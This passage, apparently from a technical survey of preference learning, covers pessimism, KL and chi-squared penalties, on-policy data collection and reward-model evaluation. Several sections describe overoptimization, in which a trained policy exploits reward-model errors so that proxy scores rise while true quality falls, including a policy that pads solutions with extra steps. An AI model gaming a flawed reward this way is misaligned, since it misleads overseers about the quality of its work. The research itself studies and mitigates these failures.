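| Ren and Xie | No penalty, several steps | One total per trajectory | Same order, with constants from the preference model |

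In the 2025 extension to choices, Zhao and colleagues define coverage so that each prompt's free constant drops out, and the estimate needs to be pessimistic only after we subtract some constant for each prompt. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, where the logistic curve is never very flat, so learning from choices needs only a constant factor more data. Wider reward ranges would bring back the exponential factor. I would rely on their lower bound for choices only when the penalty is strong, because the theorem and its proof give different formulas for weak penalties.

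Ren and Xie find that recording one total per trajectory, instead of a reward at every step, multiplies the achievable loss by $H$. The learner then needs order $H^4C/\epsilon^2$ trajectories, and the order is the same if the logs contain comparisons of whole trajectories instead of totals. But if a trajectory counts only when every step succeeds, some problems require order $2^H$ trajectories even with good coverage, which is about a million for 20 steps.

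### Does a KL penalty prevent overoptimization?

When developers train a policy to maximize a fitted reward, the true reward often rises at first and then falls, which is called overoptimization. Zhu and colleagues saw the existing practice of keeping the new policy close to the original as a way to add pessimism, and offered their theory as a justification. Liu reports that Huang and colleagues argued in 2024 that a KL penalty does not prevent overoptimization under best-policy coverage, and that they proposed a chi-squared-type penalty instead.

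An example shows what worries the critics. Response A makes up 99% of a log of 10,000 records, and 200 rare responses share the other 1%. Rewards are 0 or 1. A earns 1 with probability 0.75, and each rare response earns 1 with probability 0.5. On average, each rare response appears 0.5 times, and about 34 of the 200 appear at least once and earn 1 every time by luck. The reference policy is the logging policy, and $\eta=40$. The table uses A's true mean as its observed average.

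| Method | Probability of A | Loss without the penalty | Loss with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, fitted rewards | 3% | 0.244 | 0.396 |
| KL, pessimistic rewards | nearly 100% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Chi-squared, fitted rewards | 98% | 0.005 | 0.007 |

The lucky responses have a total reference probability of only 0.17%, and best-policy coverage is almost perfect, at 1.01. But the KL-regularized policy multiplies their odds relative to A by $e^{40\times0.25}$, or about 22,000, while the chi-squared policy gives them only 11 times their reference probability. In this example, the critics are right by either measure of loss. With a strong penalty ($\eta=1$), however, the KL-regularized policy with fitted rewards gives A more than 99% of the time. The lucky responses overtake A only near $\eta=25$.

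Liu proves a similar failure for observed rewards. When the number of rarely seen actions grows in proportion to $n$, a learner that doesn't adjust its estimates for uncertainty can lose a constant fraction of the possible reward, even if the logs cover the best policy well. This happens once $\eta$ times the range of total reward exceeds order $\log n$. The pessimistic algorithm doesn't fail on this problem, so a weak KL penalty is not a substitute for pessimism.

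So why not just keep the penalty strong? That depends on whether the penalty is part of what we care about. Let $\pi$ be any policy we would like to match in plain reward, $D(\pi)$ its divergence from the reference policy, and $\hat\pi$ the learned policy. The earlier inequality between ordinary and KL-regularized regret has a counterpart for a single policy and any penalty:

$$\text{reward}(\pi)-\text{reward}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{D(\pi)}{\eta}+\text{regularized loss of }\hat\pi.$$

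If $\pi$ has coverage $C(\pi)$, then $D(\pi)$ is at most $\log C(\pi)$ for KL and $(C(\pi)-1)/2$ for chi-squared. With ten responses, 100,000 samples, a target policy with coverage 5 and $\eta=8$, the regularized loss under the chi-squared penalty is of order 0.0008, ignoring constants. But the first term is 0.25, so the guarantee on plain reward is about 300 times weaker. For KL, the first term is 0.20.

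As in online learning, a learner judged on plain reward has to weaken the penalty. With chi-squared, the two terms balance near $\eta=140$ and add up to about 0.03. More generally, the best choice of $\eta$ gives a loss of order $\sqrt{C(\pi)/n}$ times the square root of the term for the reward family. The loss in plain reward therefore still depends on coverage, through the first term, and chi-squared avoids a coverage assumption only if the loss includes the penalty.

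Weakening a KL penalty makes fitted rewards dangerous, because the guarantee without pessimism grows like $e^\eta$. Pessimistic rewards avoid this. Since $\hat r\le r$, and $\hat\pi$ is the best KL-regularized policy for $\hat r$,

$$\text{reward}(\pi)-\text{reward}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\hat r]+\frac{\log C(\pi)}{\eta}.$$

The first term is of order $\sqrt{KC(\pi)/n}$, and the second shrinks as the penalty weakens. A KL penalty combined with pessimism can therefore do well in plain reward too. The objection applies to a KL penalty without pessimism, when the penalty is as weak as high plain reward requires.

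These methods are hard to put into practice for language models. The chi-squared policy needs reference probabilities but no counts, which is an advantage with long texts. Explicit pessimism needs a measure of uncertainty for texts that are not in the log. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network, and they point to approximations.

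### Collecting fresh comparisons

Pessimism makes the best use of a poor log, but it can't add information. If a learner can collect new comparisons, it can also train on a first batch, use the improved policy to collect the next batch, and repeat.

Kim, Yun and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (January 2026). In their model, every policy has the form $\pi_\theta(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(y)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the base policy, which is also the reference policy, and $\phi(y)$ lists known features of the response. The target is the best KL-regularized policy, whose parameter $\theta^\star$ lies within distance $R$ of the base policy. People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The coverage measure compares how much the features vary under two policies, and $C(r)$ is its worst value when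 the sampling policy is within distance $r$ of the target.

Let $\epsilon$ now be the error in $\theta$. For rewards of bounded size, and leaving out logarithms and dependence on the number of features, the number of comparisons required is

$$\text{base policy only: }\ \frac{C(R)}{\epsilon^2},\qquad\text{fresh batches: }\ \max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\;C(R)\log\frac R\epsilon\Big\}.$$

The first expression is a worst-case lower bound for every method that learns only from the base policy's responses. It is consistent with the $1/\epsilon$ rates for suboptimality because the KL-regularized loss is proportional to the square of the parameter error. The second is an upper bound for direct preference optimization in rounds, and it holds when each batch exceeds a threshold of order $C(R)$. The term that involves coverage now grows like $\log(R/\epsilon)$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. The term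 without coverage still grows like $1/\epsilon^2$ because any finite sample leaves some noise.

Suppose $R=10$ and $C(R)=e^{10}$, or about 22,000. For an error of 0.1, the first formula gives 2.2 million comparisons and the second gives about 100,000. For an error of 0.01, they give 220 million and 1 million. At this smaller error, the noise term determines the second figure.

A rough calculation shows why rounds help so much. Suppose $C(r)=e^r$ and a batch of 22,000 comparisons reduces the squared error to $C(r)/22{,}000$, where $r$ is the error before the batch. Starting from 10, the error falls to 1 after the first batch, 0.011 after the second and 0.007 after the third, and more rounds of the same size bring little improvement. The first batch is barely informative enough to move the policy close to the target, but the second then comes from a policy that covers the target about 8,000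 times better. Collecting all 66,000 comparisons from the base policy would leave an error of about 0.6.

Kim and colleagues also show that equal batches are wasteful if coverage improves fast enough. It is then better to make the first batch large, because coverage is still poor, and the last one large, for precision, with smaller batches in between. In their experiments with language models, training in rounds outperformed training on fixed data and improved steadily with each round.

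If the base policy almost never gives the responses that the target requires, a learner that collects fresh data still needs about $C(R)$ samples to see them, because it starts by sampling from that policy. The theory also assumes that the labels follow the true preferences. When another model supplies the labels, the policy converges to that model's preferences instead.

To avoid this wait, Kim and colleagues draw half of each batch from the latest policy and half from a fixed distribution of prompts and responses, constructed to measure every direction in feature space reasonably well. This mixture removes the dependence on coverage and reaches the target accuracy in two rounds. Developers could choose the fixed distribution's responses before training begins, so data prepared in advance can be very informative if someone selects it for the purpose. However, developers must solve a separate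 design problem for every prompt, and they need a way to produce responses that the base policy would almost never give.

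## Why can a reward model that predicts choices still lead to bad decisions?

Developers usually test a reward model by holding back part of the log and counting how often the model scores the chosen response higher. This gives an average over logged pairs, but a trained policy's loss depends on the responses it gives. Training moves the policy towards the responses with the highest scores, including any that the model scores too high.

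### How 99% accuracy permits a large loss

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The logging policy, which is also the reference policy, gives C once in 400 times and otherwise gives A and B equally often. A reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 1.5. Only 1% of the logged pairs with two different responses include C, so the model ranks 99% of them correctly. But a policy that maximizes the fitted reward always gives C, the worst response.

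The table shows the best KL-regularized policy for these fitted rewards as the penalty weakens.

| η | Probability of C | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 42% | 1.21 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 99% | 1.50 | 0.01 |

At first, probability moves mostly from B to A, where the model is right, so the true reward rises. The true reward starts falling before C overtakes A near $\eta=10.6$. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an output with a 2% base probability gets the highest reward because of a spurious component in the score.

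Coverage connects the two kinds of error. Let $\epsilon$ be the average absolute error of the fitted reward $\hat r$ over logged responses, and let $\hat\pi$ maximize $\hat r$. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as the best policy $\pi^\star$ under $\hat r$,

$$\text{reward}(\pi^\star)-\text{reward}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[r-\hat r]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r]\;\le\;\big(C(\pi^\star)+C(\hat\pi)\big)\,\epsilon.$$

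Here $\epsilon$ is only 0.00375, but the policy that always answers C has a coverage of 400. The bound is therefore about 1.5, and the actual loss is 1.

If the logging policy is fixed and gives every response some probability, the largest possible coverage is finite, and a small enough $\epsilon$ guarantees a small loss. But for any fixed $\epsilon$, some logging policy gives a bad response so rarely that the error on it hardly affects the average. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves both results for general decision problems and shows that similar failures remain possible when training penalizes departures from a reference policy.

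More comparisons of the same kind can help. A log of 100,000 pairs would include C about 500 times, which is plenty to correct its score if the model is flexible enough. Extra comparisons help less when each new batch also brings new rare responses.

### Overoptimization in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

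They measured optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

$$d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back at its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

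Random error alone doesn't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, the expected gold reward still rises with the proxy score, though only half as fast when the gold reward and the noise have equal variances. For the gold score to fall, the errors have to be concentrated in the responses that optimization favours, as in the example with C.

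In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that larger logs brought diminishing gains. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached. This score grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for growth proportional to $M$. Growth proportional to $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$.

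Their theory gives a reason for such slow growth. Suppose the rewards of responses are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$. A log of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and provides no information about the others. The best of $2M$ Gaussian draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above the mean, so even perfect use of the log can't gain more than that. A policy with KL divergence $K$ from the reference policy can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the first limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The KL budget should therefore grow like $\log M$, because a larger budget adds risk without adding much possible gain.

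Overoptimization also occurs when the reward comes from a language model that grades answers against written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A constant bias in either judge could not explain why one score fell while the other rose.

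Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion was a reliable target. In the science run, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. The peak score barely changed, and the score still declined afterward.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

Earlier evidence was mixed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy predicted people's preferences for the tuned models better than the other metrics tested. It also found that a reward model's performance in its weaker areas predicted those preferences better than its average performance did, which makes sense if training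 steers the policy toward outputs the reward model judges poorly.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the gold standard. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They then changed the accuracy metric so as not to penalise a wrong ranking when all the rejected responses scored below the policy's current average, since training is unlikely to favour those responses. This usually improved the correlation, but it remained weak.

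*RewardBench 2* (2025) shows that, among good reward models, a higher benchmark score does not always lead to a better policy. In one group of eight reward models, scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. The lowest-scoring model produced the best policy under PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, although all eight policies were within 1.2 points of each other. *R-Align* (2026) found a much larger difference between policies trained with two judges of similar benchmark accuracy. One policy kept improving, while the other collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, even though its training reward rose steadily.

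*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports cases where training with a more accurate judge produced a worse policy. The task was creative writing, and the gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge gave higher ratings to policies trained with the verdict-only judges. One judge also produced better policies at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

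This result may not carry over to human readers. The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, about half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line.

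Part of the problem is the data used to measure accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's responses, which can differ a lot from those in a benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks, so choosing a better benchmark can help, but a fixed test set doesn't change with the policy during training.

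### One reward for people who disagree

A better reward model would have fixed the problems described so far, but when the choices come from a mixed population, even a model that fits them perfectly can score the wrong response highest.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users get 1 point more from response A, which leaves the grant out, and 20% get 10 points more from response B, which explains it. Each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards. People then choose A with probability

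$$0.8\,\sigma(1)+0.2\,\sigma(-10)\approx0.585.$$

A single Bradley–Terry model fits these choices exactly by giving A a reward 0.34 higher than B's. But B gives higher average welfare, by $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$ points. The fitted reward ranks the two responses in the wrong order because each choice counts only once, however strong the preference behind it. If the low-income students gained 20 points from B instead of 10, the choices would look almost the same.

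More comparisons of this kind don't help. A second population in which everyone gets 0.34 points more from A would produce the same 58.5% win rate. The KL divergence in the two-point test is then exactly zero, so even an unlimited log of single, anonymous choices can't separate the two populations. A policy that gives A with probability $p$ loses $1.2p$ in the first population and $0.34(1-p)$ in the second. Whatever $p$ is, the policy loses at least 0.27 in one of them.

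In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) let utilities lie between 0 and 1 and multiply utility differences by $\beta$ in the choice formula. They show that if each person makes one comparison, then for every method there is a population for which the best possible average utility is at least about $\beta/2$ times what the method achieves, even with comparisons from unlimited people. At $\beta=5$, that factor is about 2.5. With a limit on the KL divergence, the factor can grow exponentially in $\beta$ for a single fitted reward, but it stays near $\beta/2$ for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy within the limit would beat in a vote.

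The earlier example with an unknown logging policy used the fact that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. To see why, let $\mu(b)$ be the probability that the logging policy gives response $b$, and $p(a,b)$ the fraction of people who choose $a$ over $b$. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives, for every response $a$,

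$$\sum_b\mu(b)\,\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)=\sum_b\mu(b)\,p(a,b).$$

The left side increases with $\hat r(a)$, so a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher fitted reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for uniformly chosen pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the result holds in the limit of infinite comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, so collecting more data or using a more flexible model would not remove the problem.

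One remedy is to ask people for numerical ratings instead of choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that averaging these ratings would recover average utility, provided people report their utilities on a common scale. The anchor questions of Fang and colleagues are a coarser version of this. Another option is to record who made each choice. If 200 low-income students all choose B, we can be fairly confident that they choose A less than 1.5% of the time, so B is worth at least 4 points more to them than A, which is enough to make B better on average. This conclusion still assumes that one point means the same thing for both groups.

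Siththaranjan and colleagues also fit a distribution of rewards to each response instead of a single number, which can show that people disagree but not who disagrees with whom. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that such models discard information about which choices came from the same annotator.

### Careless and contrary annotators

Annotators may also agree about what is good but differ in how reliably they report it. Suppose A's reward is 2 points above B's, so that reliable annotators choose A 88% of the time. If 40% of the labels come from people who systematically report the opposite, A's overall win rate falls to 58%, and the fitted difference shrinks from 2 to 0.31. The order is still right, so collecting more labels is enough to identify the better response, but it won't restore the size of the difference, which matters for the best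 KL-regularized policy. If more than half of the labels were reversed in this way, the order would be wrong too.

Knowing who gave each label makes it possible to do better. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give annotator $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and assume that

$$P_k(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r(A)-r(B))\big).$$

A trust value near zero means that an annotator's labels are noise, while a negative value means that they are informative once the learner reverses them. The method fits the rewards and trust values together. Annotators don't need to judge the same pairs, as long as their comparisons overlap enough to link them.

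No amount of logged data can show which group of annotators is contrary, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most annotators are reliable. In simulations where that was true, their method found the right sign about 99% of the time. A few questions with known answers would determine the sign directly.

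Some annotators may have a reason to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this can sometimes move the fitted rewards in the annotators' favour, as insincere voting can under the Borda count. A learner that treats every label as sincere then gets a precise estimate of rewards that don't reflect the annotators' actual preferences.

### When people judge decisions instead of rewards

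The usual model for tasks with several steps assumes people prefer the sequence of steps with the higher total reward so far. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people instead prefer the sequence with less regret, meaning the one that gave up less of the achievable reward. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to reasoning in language models. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue and what its author could have done instead.

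Suppose a complete solution to a maths problem is worth 10 points. One draft has earned 1 point, but its approach can earn only 2 more. Another has earned nothing yet but can still earn all 10. The first draft has more points so far, but its regret is 7 and the second draft's is 0, so a person who judges by regret prefers the second.

When actions have predictable effects and there is no discounting, the negative regret of a sequence is

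$$\sum r+V(\text{end})-V(\text{start}),$$

where $V$ is the most that anyone could still earn from that point. A model of summed rewards can fit these choices perfectly by using the reward $r+V(s')-V(s)$ for a step from $s$ to $s'$. This is the shaping ambiguity from inverse reinforcement learning, so more comparisons of unfinished drafts can't show which account of people's judgments is right.

As in the bus-engine example, the mistake matters mainly when the situation changes. If the assistant gets a new tool that can fix the first draft, the true values of $V$ change, but the fitted rewards still contain the old ones. The zero point is also a problem, because comparisons between drafts of equal length don't determine a constant added to every step. If the fitted model adds 0.1 per step, a policy that maximizes total reward will pad its solutions with extra steps.

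People could instead compare complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers then start from the same point and no further reward follows either one, so the terms with $V$ cancel and the two accounts agree. Kim and colleagues report better results with their method on mathematical reasoning and human preference data, but a better policy is only indirect evidence about how people judge.

### When a wrong reward model is good enough

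Some errors in a reward model don't lead to bad decisions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if the model is off only by a constant, best-of-$n$ sampling can't do systematic harm however large $n$ is. The same holds for any distortion that preserves the order of the rewards, though a KL-regularized policy also depends on the sizes of the differences between them.

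A wrong choice model can be similarly harmless. Suppose everyone shares the same rewards, but the probability of choosing one response over another is some increasing function of the reward difference other than the logistic one. A response with a higher reward then wins more often against every opponent, so its average win rate is higher. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks the responses correctly under every logging policy that covers them, even though it gets the reward differences wrong. This argument fails for the mixed population because its members don't share the same rewards.

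Errors that change the order of responses can also be harmless if they are small. If the fitted reward is within $e$ of the true reward for every response the policy can give, choosing the highest-scoring response loses at most $2e$ in true reward. If the best response's true reward is more than $2e$ above every other's, it will also have the highest score and be chosen.

Shang and colleagues add that the effect of an error depends on the starting policy and how long training lasts. The simplest form of policy-gradient training reinforces a response at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. In this section's opening example, training initially reinforces A 66 times as fast as C, although C has the higher score. Training would therefore improve the policy at first but ruin it if continued long enough.

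Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a common response is worth 0.8, a rare one is worth 1 and the others are worth −1. With accurate scores, the policy first learns to favor the common response and can stall there for a very long time. Scoring that response at −1 prevents the stall. Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model to satisfy two constraints at once. With half credit for each constraint, the model sometimes learned only the easier one, but it could learn both when rewarded only for full success.

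A reward model can stay reliable throughout a run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model for 100 steps on questions with known answers, using a judge that never saw the answer key. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run, with no sign of overoptimization. The researchers could establish this because they checked all 25,600 of the policy's answers against the key. Essays and advice have no key, so the equivalent check is to keep asking people about the current policy's responses.
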